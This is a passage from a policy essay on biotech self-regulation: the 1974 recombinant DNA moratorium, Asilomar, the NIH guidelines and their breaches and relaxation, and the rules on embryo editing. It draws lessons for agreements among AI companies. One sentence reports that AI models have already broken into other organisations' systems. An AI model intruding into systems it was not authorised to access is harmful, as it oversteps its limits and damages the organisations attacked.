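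The participants voted for a committee and did not propose to stop any research. Nobody had to give anything up, which probably helped the motion pass. But they also voted to publish the letter, and *Science* printed it, which made it harder for the academy to let the matter drop.

### The Berg committee and the moratorium, 1974

The academy's president, Philip Handler, turned to Berg, who gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. By then Berg had reason to doubt that individual restraint was enough to prevent the danger. Other laboratories were asking for plasmids, the small rings of DNA that can carry new genes into bacteria, and some of the scientists asking planned to do the tumour virus experiment that he had given up. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled in Time's *DOOMSDAY*.

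The committee published its answer in *Science* on 26 July 1974. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, made four requests:

1. Scientists everywhere should voluntarily defer two types of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.
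2. Scientists should think carefully before linking any animal DNA to bacterial DNA, because many animal cells contain sequences that also occur in tumour viruses.
3. The director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of this research, should consider setting up a committee to oversee tests of the hazards and write guidelines.
4. Scientists from all over the world should meet early in the following year to decide what to do next.

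The committee was therefore asking for much less than a halt to genetic engineering. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, counts three types of experiment in the moratorium, but the letter includes only two and calls for care about a third. A biologist could tell from the list whether a planned experiment was on it. Grace reports that the committee kept the list short partly so that others would accept it.

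The signatories acknowledged that their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay some worthwhile experiments and perhaps end others. Boyer and his collaborator Stanley Cohen of Stanford signed too, though they were among the people best placed to do the experiments being paused.

Many scientists protested, but both Grace and the National Library of Medicine say that the whole field observed the moratorium. Nobody enforced it. It was due to end at the international meeting and lasted only about seven months. In the repeated game described in the last section, a fixed end date gives players a reason to cheat.

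Scientists' need to publish probably made up for this. Biologists gain from an experiment mainly by publishing it, and publishing one of the deferred experiments would have revealed that they had done it. An AI company, by contrast, can make money from a model without telling anyone how it trained it. A scientist who broke the moratorium and kept quiet would have left little trace, which limits how much anyone can know about how well it was followed.

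### The conference at Asilomar, 1975

The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar Conference Center in Pacific Grove, California. About 150 people attended, including 52 scientists from 15 countries outside the United States, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers. Later accounts differ slightly. For example, the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* lists more than 140 biologists from the United States and twelve other countries.

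Berg organised it with David Baltimore of MIT, Sydney Brenner of the British Medical Research Council, Richard Roblin of Harvard and Maxine Singer of NIH. Three working groups assessed the hazards beforehand, one each for plasmids, animal viruses and the DNA of more complex organisms. The programme covered new research as well as safety, because the organisers thought scientists would get bored with a meeting about risks alone.

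The participants had to decide whether to end the pause and, if so, on what conditions. The organisers doubted until the end that the participants would agree. Berg, Singer and James Watson, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA, all noticed that people considered their own experiments safe but accepted that others' might not be. Even Pollack admitted that he would probably have rationalised away his concerns if his own work had been at stake.

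On the last evening, Roger Dworkin, a law professor who had written to Berg asking to speak, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if recombinant DNA research harmed someone. According to Grace, the talk frightened the audience and encouraged them to produce recommendations the next day. Many scientists also worried that the government would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves.

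Biologists could fear lawsuits and legislation even if they weren't concerned for the public. The threat of a lawsuit makes breaking a rule less attractive, and the threat of legislation makes having no rule worse for everybody. A biologist who thought the hazards were imaginary could therefore still vote for precautions. Likewise, rival AI developers don't have to settle how dangerous AI is before they agree on safety rules.

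The organisers had meant to avoid a vote and issue a statement in their own name, but participants insisted on voting and backed the recommendations overwhelmingly. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, voted against them, as did Watson and Cohen, although both had signed the 1974 letter. The organisers then edited the text, and some participants disliked the changes.

Henry Bourne, who wrote a book about the science of that period, uses accounts by Cohen and Boyer to argue that some people were too afraid to speak or vote as they thought. Cohen and Boyer were critics of the process, so their accounts need some caution. But Grace also describes a working group that disagreed with the recommendations and could not get its view published at length alongside them. The vote may therefore overstate how much people agreed.

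### Matching the precautions to the risk

The participants agreed that most of the work could resume with suitable containment, meaning barriers that keep organisms from escaping. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, set out the principles that scientists should build containment into the design of every experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible. *Science* published the statement on 6 June 1975 as *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*.

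The statement has four levels, each of which adds precautions to the one before:

| Level | Expected hazard | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists can assess it accurately and expect very little | Laboratory coats, no food or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | A new kind of organism, but probably no more harmful than the original | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates a fine spray |
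| Moderate | A real chance of causing disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, air pressure below that outside, microbes that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Possibly severe harm to workers or the public | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, thoroughly tested weakened microbes |

Physical containment uses barriers such as airlocks and gloves, while biological containment uses bacteria and plasmids that can hardly survive or spread outside the laboratory, so that an escape is less dangerous. The participants expected weakened strains to make the research safer "by many orders of magnitude", and they agreed to share improved strains freely with all interested researchers. This made the rules easier for every laboratory to follow, including those that could not have developed such strains themselves.

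The graded scale probably did more to make agreement possible than any argument about the dangers. If the only choice had been to allow or forbid an experiment, people who disagreed about the risk would have had to vote on opposite sides. With four levels, they could compromise on a stricter or looser one. They could also treat their choice as provisional, since the organisers called the assignments interim and expected to revise them up or down.

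The scale did not cover every experiment. Participants at the conference still wanted scientists to defer work with DNA from highly dangerous disease organisms, work with toxin genes, and batches of more than ten litres that could make harmful products.

The AI companies' Seoul commitments also tie safeguards to risk, but each company sets its own thresholds. The biologists rated all experiments on one risk scale, so a laboratory could see whether a rival was working under less strict safeguards.

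### How NIH turned the recommendations into rules, 1975 to 1976

NIH had set up an advisory committee in October 1974, as Berg's group had requested. It met for the first time just after Asilomar and recommended that NIH use the conference's statement as temporary guidelines.

The permanent rules took more than a year to write. A subcommittee under David Hogness of Stanford drafted a text, which the full committee revised at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in July 1975. Critics then wrote to complain, most of them that the draft was too lax and others that it was too strict. A second subcommittee, led by Elizabeth Kutter of Evergreen State College, produced another version. In December the committee compared all three versions line by line and voted on each item.

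NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, also sought a broader range of views by taking the draft to a public meeting of his own advisory committee in February 1976, with added consultants on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment. He released the guidelines on 23 June 1976, and the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, published them on 7 July. The guidelines set stricter conditions for research than the Asilomar statement, according to NIH (1976).

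According to Singer (1977), *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, the guidelines gave every permitted experiment with *E. coli* a physical containment level from P1 to P4 and a biological containment level from EK1 to EK3. P1 meant ordinary good laboratory practice, and P4 meant a sealed facility like those used for the most dangerous germs. EK1 was a standard laboratory strain that rarely settles in the human gut. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the strain so that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 strains had to pass further tests in animals.

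Two experiments show how much the requirements could differ. In both, a scientist cuts up all of an organism's DNA and puts the random pieces into *E. coli*.

| Source of the DNA | Reason for the rating | Asilomar, 1975 | NIH, 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monkey or other primate | The pieces may include hidden viruses, or genes that would act in humans | Moderate, with weakened microbes | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
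| A harmless bacterium that swaps genes with *E. coli* in nature | Nature probably makes the same combinations already | Minimal | P1 with EK1 |

The primate experiment was difficult to do in January 1977 because nobody had yet submitted an EK3 strain for approval, so scientists needed one of the few P4 laboratories. For the other experiment, they needed little more than clean working habits and the usual strain.

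Scientists could also qualify for a lower containment level by reducing the uncertainty about risk. Random pieces of bird DNA required P3 and EK2. If a scientist first purified the desired piece to 99% and had evidence that it contained no harmful genes, the requirement fell by one step, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. The rule gave researchers a selfish reason to find out whether their experiments were dangerous. AI companies would have a similar reason if better evidence about a model's safety let them release it under lighter conditions.

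The guidelines also decided which experiments from the 1974 letter could go ahead. Scientists could put DNA from many animal viruses into *E. coli*, but only under P4 containment with EK2 or P3 containment with EK3. NIH still barred them from transferring the genes for very powerful toxins and from giving microbes new drug resistance that might make a medicine useless. It also forbade the release of any recombinant organism into the environment.

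NIH enforced the guidelines through grant applications. A scientist had to estimate the hazards and describe the precautions, the institution had to certify that it had suitable facilities, and NIH's scientific reviewers checked both. Fredrickson planned to send the guidelines to about 25,000 NIH grantees and contractors and to ask journals to have authors describe their containment procedures.

At first the guidelines applied only to research supported by the NIH (Congressional Research Service, 1982). By January 1977, Singer reports, the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense and two other federal agencies had applied them to their own grantees. Britain wrote similar rules but did not ban any experiment outright. Members of Congress and state and local legislators proposed legal controls, but according to the National Library of Medicine, none became law.

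The outcome was only partly self-regulation. Scientists called the pause and designed the system, but a government agency decided the final terms and could cut off funding to anyone who ignored them.

### Criticisms of Asilomar

The people who knew the most about recombinant DNA also had the most to gain if the research continued. Critics accused the organisers of deliberately excluding specialists in health and the environment. Grace finds some evidence to the contrary, since the organisers seem to have chosen participants partly for their concern about the consequences, though participants with that concern could still have wanted to resume their research.

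The agenda was also narrow. The organisers explicitly left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans. The historian Sheldon Krimsky objected that the conference dealt with the experiments its participants wanted to do, and ignored commercial projects and possible misuse. One working group did warn about military applications and recommended an international treaty to ban them.

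*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, treats genetic engineering at the time of Asilomar as lacking AI's mixture of military and civilian uses. But the working group's warning suggests that scientists already foresaw military uses and that the organisers kept the subject off the programme.

Baltimore and Berg replied that the conference succeeded largely because it kept to scientific questions. They think a similar meeting could not settle disputes such as the one over stem cells, where people disagree about ethics. Berg also believes that the presence of so many journalists kept Asilomar from looking like a secret meeting that imposed its conclusions on everybody else, and that scientists won public trust by raising the dangers themselves.

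Their defence persuasively explains how the participants reached agreement in four days. It answers the critics less well, because it leaves open who should have dealt with weapons and human genetic engineering, and when. The organisers of a meeting of AI developers could copy the narrow agenda, but they ought to say where the omitted subjects will be discussed.

Asilomar's success is also hard to judge because the danger turned out to be very small. Scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known this in 1975. Grace thinks the precautions would have reduced the danger somewhat if it had been real, but the weakened *E. coli* proved hardier than its designers believed. It is also unclear whether the participants would have given up a large part of their research if it had looked more dangerous, since many of them wanted to continue it and keep outsiders from regulating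 it. The case is good evidence that rivals can agree on a short pause and on graded precautions, but poor evidence that they could agree to close down a field.

Around 2025, the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference, historians added European events to the story. In 1971, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, about eighty people at a European summer school in Erice, Sicily, debated the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering until around midnight after a lecture by Berg. This was two years before the Gordon conference, which many accounts treat as the beginning. The European Molecular Biology Organization later had its own advisory committee on recombinant DNA.

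*Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* shows that people were already widely discussing human genetic engineering in the early 1970s. Many scientists disliked the term for its negative associations, and in 1973 one medical magazine promised "No Brave New World but Brand New Medical Potentials". The public already knew about the subject when the organisers of Asilomar set it aside. They can't have simply overlooked it, and leaving it out may have been tactically wise.

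*Money and murder*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, concentrates on the "dark side" of the meeting, but even it credits the participants with safety protocols that remain in force in the United States and have influenced rules worldwide. The protocols are much less strict than they were in 1976. Grace found that by 2015 the guidelines placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research, because scientists had relaxed them as evidence of safety came in.

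### Conditions then and in AI now

The recombinant DNA researchers were a small community, which the British astronomer Martin Rees suspects made voluntary agreement easier. Vermeer adds that they shared values and broadly agreed that the risks deserved attention. Nuclear physicists had a similar advantage in 1939 and 1940, when Leo Szilard tried to keep their findings from reaching Germany. He could contact many of the leading scientists himself, and the National Academy of Sciences and the journals eventually set up a way to hold back sensitive papers. Szilard does not seem to have acted under threat of legislation, so such a threat may be helpful but not essential.

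Frontier AI developers are also few, but agreement among them is harder than their number suggests. Six company leaders signed the 2026 Accord, fewer than the scientists who signed Berg's letter. Berg could cancel an experiment in his own laboratory and lose little except time and perhaps some credit, whereas the head of an AI company has to answer to investors and may lose customers and staff to a rival that carries on.

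Public grants funded most of the biologists' work. A few commercial organisations already took part in the discussions around Asilomar, but the seven-month pause threatened careers more than revenues. According to Grace, Berg later advised publicly funded scientists to ally with the public early, before companies have a stake in the research. AI developers can't follow that advice, because private companies already lead the work.

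Like AI developers, the biologists lacked good data on the risks, but they could describe an experiment before anyone did it, rate it by the source of its DNA, and test whether a weakened strain survived outside the laboratory. Within a few years they had enough experience to relax the rules. An AI model is harder to rate this way because the same model can write a poem or attack a computer network, and its developer may learn of some abilities only after training it. A rule for AI might therefore need to base its precautions on tests of each model as well as the developer's plans.

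Some differences have shrunk since people first compared the two fields. In 2015 Grace noted that leading biologists had themselves warned of near-term dangers, while AI researchers rarely led efforts on AI risk, and most of those efforts concerned dangers at least fifteen years away. Now the heads of AI companies warn about their own technology, and their models have already broken into other organisations' systems.

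Vermeer argued in 2024 that a moratorium on AI research was unlikely to succeed without agreement on the risks, and pointed to a 2023 call for a pause that even many of its signatories ignored. In September 2026 the biggest labs endorsed slower development, which suggests that agreement on the risks has grown. But each lab's proposal depended on the other labs, so agreement on the risks may not be enough.

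The largest remaining difference is probably the power of the funder. NIH paid for most recombinant DNA research, so a laboratory that ignored the guidelines could lose its income, and each laboratory had good reason to expect its rivals to comply. No single body pays for frontier AI, so a government that wanted similar influence would need to control something else that developers can't do without. Vermeer notes that successful controls on technology have mostly worked through physical things that officials can monitor, such as nuclear material. For AI the obvious candidate is specialised computing hardware, but controlling it would stop working if developers could build dangerous models on ordinary computers.

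## Keeping scientists' rules once companies arrive: recombinant DNA and embryo editing

The NIH guidelines of 1976 bound only laboratories that took federal money. By 1979 companies were applying to grow recombinant organisms in industrial quantities, and most followed the guidelines although no federal law required it. Scientists have had less success with a later rule against starting a pregnancy with a genetically edited embryo. One researcher broke it in 2018, and several startups have since raised money to develop embryo editing.

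### Bills in Congress and laws in Cambridge

Some companies had taken part from the start. Peterson notes that senior researchers from General Electric, Merck, Roche and Searle attended Asilomar because the organisers expected large-scale industrial production to create the greatest hazards. During the 1974 moratorium, one supplier of DNA-cutting enzymes told a customer, in a printed notice enclosed with a shipment, not to use them for the deferred experiments. Makers of synthetic DNA later wrote a code for screening orders. But researchers at a conference couldn't commit their employers to rules, let alone companies that didn't exist yet.

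A committee of federal agencies concluded that only a new law could extend the guidelines to all private research, according to *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* by Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time.

Members of Congress tried to pass a law governing recombinant DNA research. Fredrickson counts twelve bills in the Congress of 1977–78. According to Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, the harshest would have stopped all the research until its risks were assessed, and others would have licensed researchers and laboratories. Two bills got through committee, but neither reached the floor of the House or Senate. A milder bill in 1980 would have required privately funded laboratories to notify the government of their work, but Congress took no action on it.

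One objection to such laws was that they would expose trade secrets. According to *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements*, which was sent to university patent officials, the administration's bill would have required a laboratory to register each project before starting it, whoever funded it. In *Memorandum on Disclosure of Confidential Information Under Recombinant DNA Statute*, Whale (1977) argued that such early disclosure would practically end the chance of getting a patent, and that the Freedom of Information Act's trade secrets exemption was not enough protection.

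In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for the US bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan gives several other reasons the bills lost momentum. NIH's advisory committee had started work and added more members from outside science. Biologists increasingly agreed that accidental harm was unlikely, and the first cloned genes drew attention to the benefits. Scientists also lobbied hard against legislation.

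The threat of legislation was useful while it lasted. In February 1977 NIH invited leading scientists to read parts of the proposed legislation, including its heavy penalties. According to Cook-Deegan, Fredrickson thought scientists who disliked the advisory committee should compare it with what Congress had in mind.

Some cities and states did pass laws, so the National Library of Medicine's statement that none of the proposed controls became law is right only for Congress. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, had temporarily halted recombinant DNA research. In February 1977 the city council ended the halt and passed an ordinance that added some restrictions to those in NIH's guidelines, on the advice of a citizens' study group. Berkeley, California, required private laboratories to follow the guidelines, and Princeton, Amherst and Emeryville passed similar measures. Maryland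 and New York passed the most comprehensive laws.

These laws applied to companies that NIH couldn't regulate, but only in the places that passed them. Fredrickson considered a patchwork of local rules one of the most serious threats of the period. A company with laboratories in several cities might well have agreed, which would have given it another reason to support a single national standard, even a voluntary one.

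### How voluntary registration worked

In May 1979 NIH's advisory committee voted nine to six, with six abstentions, for making the guidelines compulsory at institutions that NIH didn't fund. Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for NIH, preferred a voluntary scheme, which became part of the guidelines in January 1980. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), a report for Congress, explains the procedure for large-scale production:

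1. The company registered its project with its own biosafety committee.
2. If it wanted to grow more than ten litres of a recombinant organism, it applied to NIH for an exception and enclosed the registration document.
3. NIH's advisory committee reviewed the application and assigned a containment level.
4. The company's own committee decided whether the factory met that level. Members of NIH's committee could visit, but only to gather information.

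Before submitting information, a company could ask the government's freedom of information officer to review it. If the officer disagreed that something was a trade secret, the company could withhold it. NIH's committee discussed industrial applications in closed session. Some members stayed away because they objected to the secrecy, so the committee lost part of its expertise. Until January 1981 it had no expert in fermentation, the process companies use to grow microbes in bulk.

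NIH could not penalise a company that broke the rules. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds", because the committee seemed to approve industrial projects but had no authority over them. This is a serious criticism of any voluntary audit, since an outside body that can't insist on seeing the evidence may still lend credibility to whatever the company does.

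Companies nevertheless had several reasons to follow the guidelines. If someone sued a company after an accident, a court would probably judge its conduct against them. Congress might still pass a law if the industry behaved badly. Compliance was also fairly cheap for drug companies, which already needed similar precautions to keep their products free of contamination. Finally, most firms knew about the rules before they invested heavily.

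The government also considered rewarding compliance with the guidelines. Officials had no legal power to impose them on privately funded laboratories, but they could offer to process patent applications faster if applicants certified that they complied, as they explained in *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*. Applicants could certify compliance "in whole or in part", so the certification might not have meant much.

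Existing laws were a weaker threat because nobody was sure they applied. The Environmental Protection Agency could regulate chemical substances, but in December 1977 its head told a Senate inquiry that it was "not at all clear" whether an organism containing recombinant DNA counted as one. Two weeks later the agency published rules on the basis that living things could count.

By 1982 most industries had decided to comply, according to Johnson, and Cook-Deegan later reached a similar conclusion about privately funded research. This is encouraging, but it is mainly evidence of what companies said they would do, and NIH had limited means of checking on them after approving their applications.

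The Office of Technology Assessment was more worried about firms that had not yet entered the business. These firms had not lived through the period when legislation seemed inevitable, and as late entrants in a race, they might take shortcuts.

### The insulin race and other breaches

The best-known breach happened at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where scientists were racing groups at Harvard and the City of Hope Hospital to clone the insulin gene. The guidelines allowed scientists to put mammalian genes only into plasmids that NIH's director had certified, and the UCSF group wanted to use a new plasmid, pBR322, that was easier to work with.

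In January 1977, NIH's advisory committee provisionally approved the plasmid pBR322 but asked for more data before certification. UCSF heard the news by telephone. Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher who had been in the United States for only six months, apparently didn't know that approval and certification were different, and he began cloning with pBR322. His colleague Peter Seeburg used the same plasmid to clone a growth hormone gene.

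Ullrich learned at a laboratory meeting on 4 February that NIH had not certified the plasmid. On 2 March he confirmed that he had the insulin gene. The head of his laboratory then talked to NIH's deputy director, and Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. He repeated the work with another plasmid, which NIH certified in April. The laboratory's directors announced the result at a press conference in May without mentioning the first attempt.

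The public found out on 30 September, when *Science* published Nicholas Wade's story. According to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977), scientists were by then asking how the group had finished so quickly when Harvard researchers were taking considerably longer over similar experiments. UCSF and NIH investigated, the Senate held hearings, and the investigators recommended no further action.

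The experiment had been safe. NIH certified pBR322, the plasmid used in it, in July, and tests suggested that it was safer than the one Ullrich had used for the second attempt, which complied with the rule. The breach still mattered, because other laboratories were waiting for permission and Congress was deciding whether to trust scientists to regulate themselves. Cook-Deegan thinks that news of it in the spring of 1977 might have led to a stricter law. That risk gave everyone who knew about the breach a reason to keep quiet, including people who had done nothing wrong.

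The breach also became an issue in a patent dispute. The drug company Eli Lilly argued that the university's researchers had knowingly used the uncertified plasmid. *Regents of the Univ. of Cal. v. Eli Lilly and Co*, the appeal opinion by Judge Lourie, recounts that a trial judge held in 1995 that the university's patents were unenforceable, and that the university appealed. The researchers had to defend their laboratory records some two decades after the experiment.

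At Harvard, an environmental group found that NIH had no formal safety agreement on file for Charles Thomas, an outspoken critic of the guidelines. Investigators concluded that he had followed the safety rules and that the agreement was missing because of bureaucratic confusion. In the meantime, his grants for recombinant DNA work were on hold for five months, a greater loss than the UCSF group initially suffered for a real breach.

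The most serious case involved Martin Cline, a department chair at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who wanted to treat patients with inherited blood diseases by adding genes to their cells. UCLA's review board considered his proposal for 14 months, and four outside experts all judged it premature. In July 1980, before the board had decided, he treated one patient in Israel and another in Italy. The board rejected his proposal the day after he finished the Italian treatment.

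Cline had told both patients that he would not use recombinant DNA, but he did. When an NIH ethicist asked about the experiments, he denied them. The *Los Angeles Times* broke the story in October. Cline resigned as department chair, lost several grants, and for three years had to attach the investigation report to new applications. Cook-Deegan considers the penalty swift and fair because it mostly damaged Cline's reputation, which he had probably hoped to improve. Breaking the rules that protected patients was much worse than breaking the DNA guidelines.

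The Office of Technology Assessment knew of three violations by April 1981 but drew no firm conclusion from the low number, because others might have gone unreported. A science writer who spent three months in a university laboratory in 1976 found it "almost chic not to know the NIH rules" among young researchers. In another case, an investigator's own graduate students seem to have raised the alarm. The known cases all came from universities, perhaps more because people were looking there than because companies behaved better.

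### Why NIH relaxed the rules

The 1976 guidelines had no procedure for changing them. Fredrickson writes that they clearly needed revision within six months, yet they stayed practically frozen for two and a half years. After that NIH relaxed them quickly:

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Exempts many experiments, lowers containment for others and adds a procedure for revision |
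| January 1980 | Lowers containment for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the strain used in about 80% of studies; many researchers now notify only a local committee |
| November 1980 | Lowers containment again; institutions no longer have to file safety agreements with NIH for the riskier experiments |
| July 1981 | Exempts experiments with *E. coli* K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Keeps the guidelines compulsory for institutions with NIH funding, with prior review of certain experiments |

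By 1985 almost all experiments were exempt, according to the National Academies.

One explanation is that scientists had learned the risk was lower than they had feared. The molecular biologists who wrote the first guidelines had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely *E. coli* K-12 was to cause an epidemic. Biologists also showed that different organisms exchange genes in nature. Proposed changes had to present "no significant risk to health or the environment", and NIH relaxed the rules first for the strain scientists knew best.

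Another explanation is that people who wanted the research to go faster got their way. Fredrickson's staff met pharmaceutical companies while revising the guidelines in 1978. Companies began applying for large-scale production the next year, and in June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that inventors could patent genetically engineered life forms, which raised the value of being first. The universities' biosafety committees asked for the 1981 exemption. David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, and Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines a voluntary code with no penalties.

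The advisory committee didn't go that far. It voted 17 to 3 for a plan that kept the rules compulsory for NIH-funded institutions, which is hard to explain if researchers and industry could dictate the result. There is less evidence of pressure from rival countries. Britain had chosen minimal rules that could develop case by case, so American scientists could point to a more flexible system abroad. But neither Fredrickson nor Johnson gives foreign competition as a reason for relaxing the guidelines. Officials might have been reluctant to admit such a motive, so its absence from these accounts doesn't rule it out.

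Evidence of lower risk seems a good explanation for the weaker containment requirements, but a poorer one for the decline in oversight. NIH gave up most of its central monitoring when it stopped collecting safety agreements for the 15–20% of experiments it had considered potentially the most dangerous. Tests on bacteria in small flasks also didn't show that industrial production was safe enough to leave to voluntary rules. Convenience and competition probably influenced those decisions more than the evidence did.

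Relaxing the rules may have helped preserve them. Cook-Deegan suspects that scientists would have broken the rules more often if the requirements had been more burdensome or scientifically doubtful. People drafting an AI rule could plan for this by specifying what evidence would justify a lighter safeguard. They could also make reporting a separate duty, so that companies keep supplying information after a safeguard is relaxed.

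### The rule against editing embryos

Most gene therapy changes cells that a patient doesn't pass on to children. Editing an embryo changes nearly every cell of the resulting person, including eggs or sperm, so later generations can inherit the change. Researchers call this heritable or germline editing.

Rules against human germline changes, which can be inherited, existed long before anyone could make such changes well. NIH's committee said in the 1980s that it would not "at present" consider proposals for them, and it kept that wording in 1985 when an advocacy group urged an outright ban. Germany made such changes a crime, while Britain set up a licensing authority but barred it from licensing them.

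The difference in wording became important in 1995, when researchers proposed a way to prevent diseases of the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy and carry a few genes of their own. Doctors would move the nucleus of the mother's egg into a donor's egg, so the child would inherit healthy mitochondria. A daughter would pass them on, which made the change heritable, but most people who wrote the bans did not have this sort of change in mind. NIH's committee could have dealt with it by changing a sentence, whereas Germany would have needed a new law. That flexibility also makes a rule easier to drop when someone with money wants to go ahead.

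In the 2010s a tool called CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen place, made it much easier to edit embryos. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos for pregnancies until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. They supported laboratory research in the meantime. The organisers had no way to enforce their statement, and they did not say who would decide whether society agreed.

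In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists in China and abroad condemned him. The Chinese government charged him with "illegal medical practices", and he served three years in prison, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*. His punishment was far heavier than Cline's, but both men were punished only after their experiments had been done.

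In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Paul Berg, called for a global moratorium on heritable editing. They proposed that countries pledge to allow none for a fixed period and then decide for themselves, subject to certain conditions. In May 2025 two scientific societies and an industry association for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. Companies that develop treatments for existing patients have a commercial reason to support a moratorium, since a scandal over edited babies could damage their business even if someone else caused it.

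### The embryo editing companies

By 2025 some investors were willing to fund what the summit had advised against. Bootstrap Bio, which hoped to eliminate inherited diseases or enhance desirable traits, was raising money in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing* (2025). Two other startups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, followed. Palmgren (2025) reported in *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing* that at first neither would say which diseases it intended to target or exactly how.

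| Company | Started | Plans | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap Bio, California | About the end of 2023 | Human trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027 | Closed in late 2025 |
| Manhattan Genomics, New York | 2025 | Correct harmful mutations in embryos | Closed by March 2026 |
| Preventive, San Francisco | 2025 | Publish laboratory research; no pregnancy planned | Gave reporters no update in spring 2026 |
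| Origin Genomics, New York | 2026 | Correct disease-causing genes in embryos | Testing its technology on cells in September 2026 |

The closures are weak evidence that the rule works. The Center for Genetics and Society reports that the companies cited money problems and internal conflict. Undark (2026) reports that Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, blamed its closure on "co-founder conflict" and then started Origin Genomics. *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* reports that she returned her investors' money but said she wanted to continue some of the same work "in a more accelerated way in the United States". Investors may have been wary partly because the technique is so controversial, but that is hard to separate from the ordinary difficulties of a startup.

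Preventive has about $30 million, and its backers include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. It says it isn't preparing to implant an edited embryo or working with a couple who want one. That is consistent with the 2015 statement. Because the statement allowed laboratory research, a company can comply for years while developing everything it would need to implant an edited embryo.

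In September 2026, Origin Genomics was still trying to show that the benefits of its technology outweigh the risks (Stein 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). The founder of Origin, one of the most determined companies, had therefore not publicly reported a pregnancy.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise trials of new treatments, but federal law bars it from considering any that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, according to Particle News' *Altman and Armstrong Back Embryo Editing Startup Preventive*. Congress has imposed this bar through the yearly laws that fund the agency, so it applies only while the current funding law includes it.

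The bar also has a geographical limit. The Genetic Literacy Project, quoting Bloomberg, reports that Bootstrap Bio considered Honduras because it could potentially avoid US rules there. Cline had gone abroad, but his university and grants still tied him to US rules.

### Why one rule held better than the other

If one laboratory broke a rule, NIH could withdraw recombinant DNA grants from its whole university, so colleagues had a reason to watch each other. The US government gave up much of this influence over embryo research by declining to fund it. Cook-Deegan describes how research on in vitro fertilisation moved to private clinics, and quotes a 1988 warning from the Office of Technology Assessment that the funding moratorium had removed the government's most direct line of authority. The embryo editing startups don't depend on federal grants.

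The law also gave companies different incentives in the two cases. Companies working with recombinant DNA wanted to avoid a law that Congress might pass, and good conduct made that law less likely. Embryo editing companies already face a bar on clinical trials in the United States, so they gain less from restraint. They may do better by moving abroad or by persuading legislators that the technique is safe. Bans are still useful, since a responsible company may obey them. But a threat of regulation can encourage an industry to police itself only while its members think their behaviour will affect the outcome.

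Breaches were hard to detect in both fields. Wade exposed the insulin breach nearly eight months after the laboratory learned of its mistake, and rumours among blood specialists exposed Cline. But the biologists' need to publish made secrecy harder, as it had during the moratorium, and rivals could judge whether a result had come suspiciously fast. A private clinic may not want to publish, and its patients have good reasons for privacy. In 1997 Cook-Deegan had heard of a pregnancy using a method like the mitochondrial one but couldn't even establish which country it was in. The 2018 breach became public because He Jiankui wanted people to know about it.

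A single breach also does more damage in embryo editing than in recombinant DNA research. Ullrich could destroy his bacteria, but nobody can undo the edits to a child, who may pass them on. Cook-Deegan found that research moratoria generally work well but that isolated individuals may violate them. Such violations were tolerable for recombinant DNA because the experiments turned out to be safe. Where a single breach could cause lasting harm, rule-makers need a way to prevent it, for instance by controlling access to equipment that the work requires.

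Companies in the two fields also had different opportunities to agree to the rules. Industrial scientists attended Asilomar, and NIH consulted companies in 1976 and again when it revised the guidelines. But none of the four embryo editing companies existed when the 2015 summit issued its statement. Their founders may have known the rule, but the companies had never promised to follow it, and investors could treat it as other people's opinion. AI agreements have the same weakness if they cover only the companies that were large enough to be invited.

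## Writing the rules on what competitors share with each other

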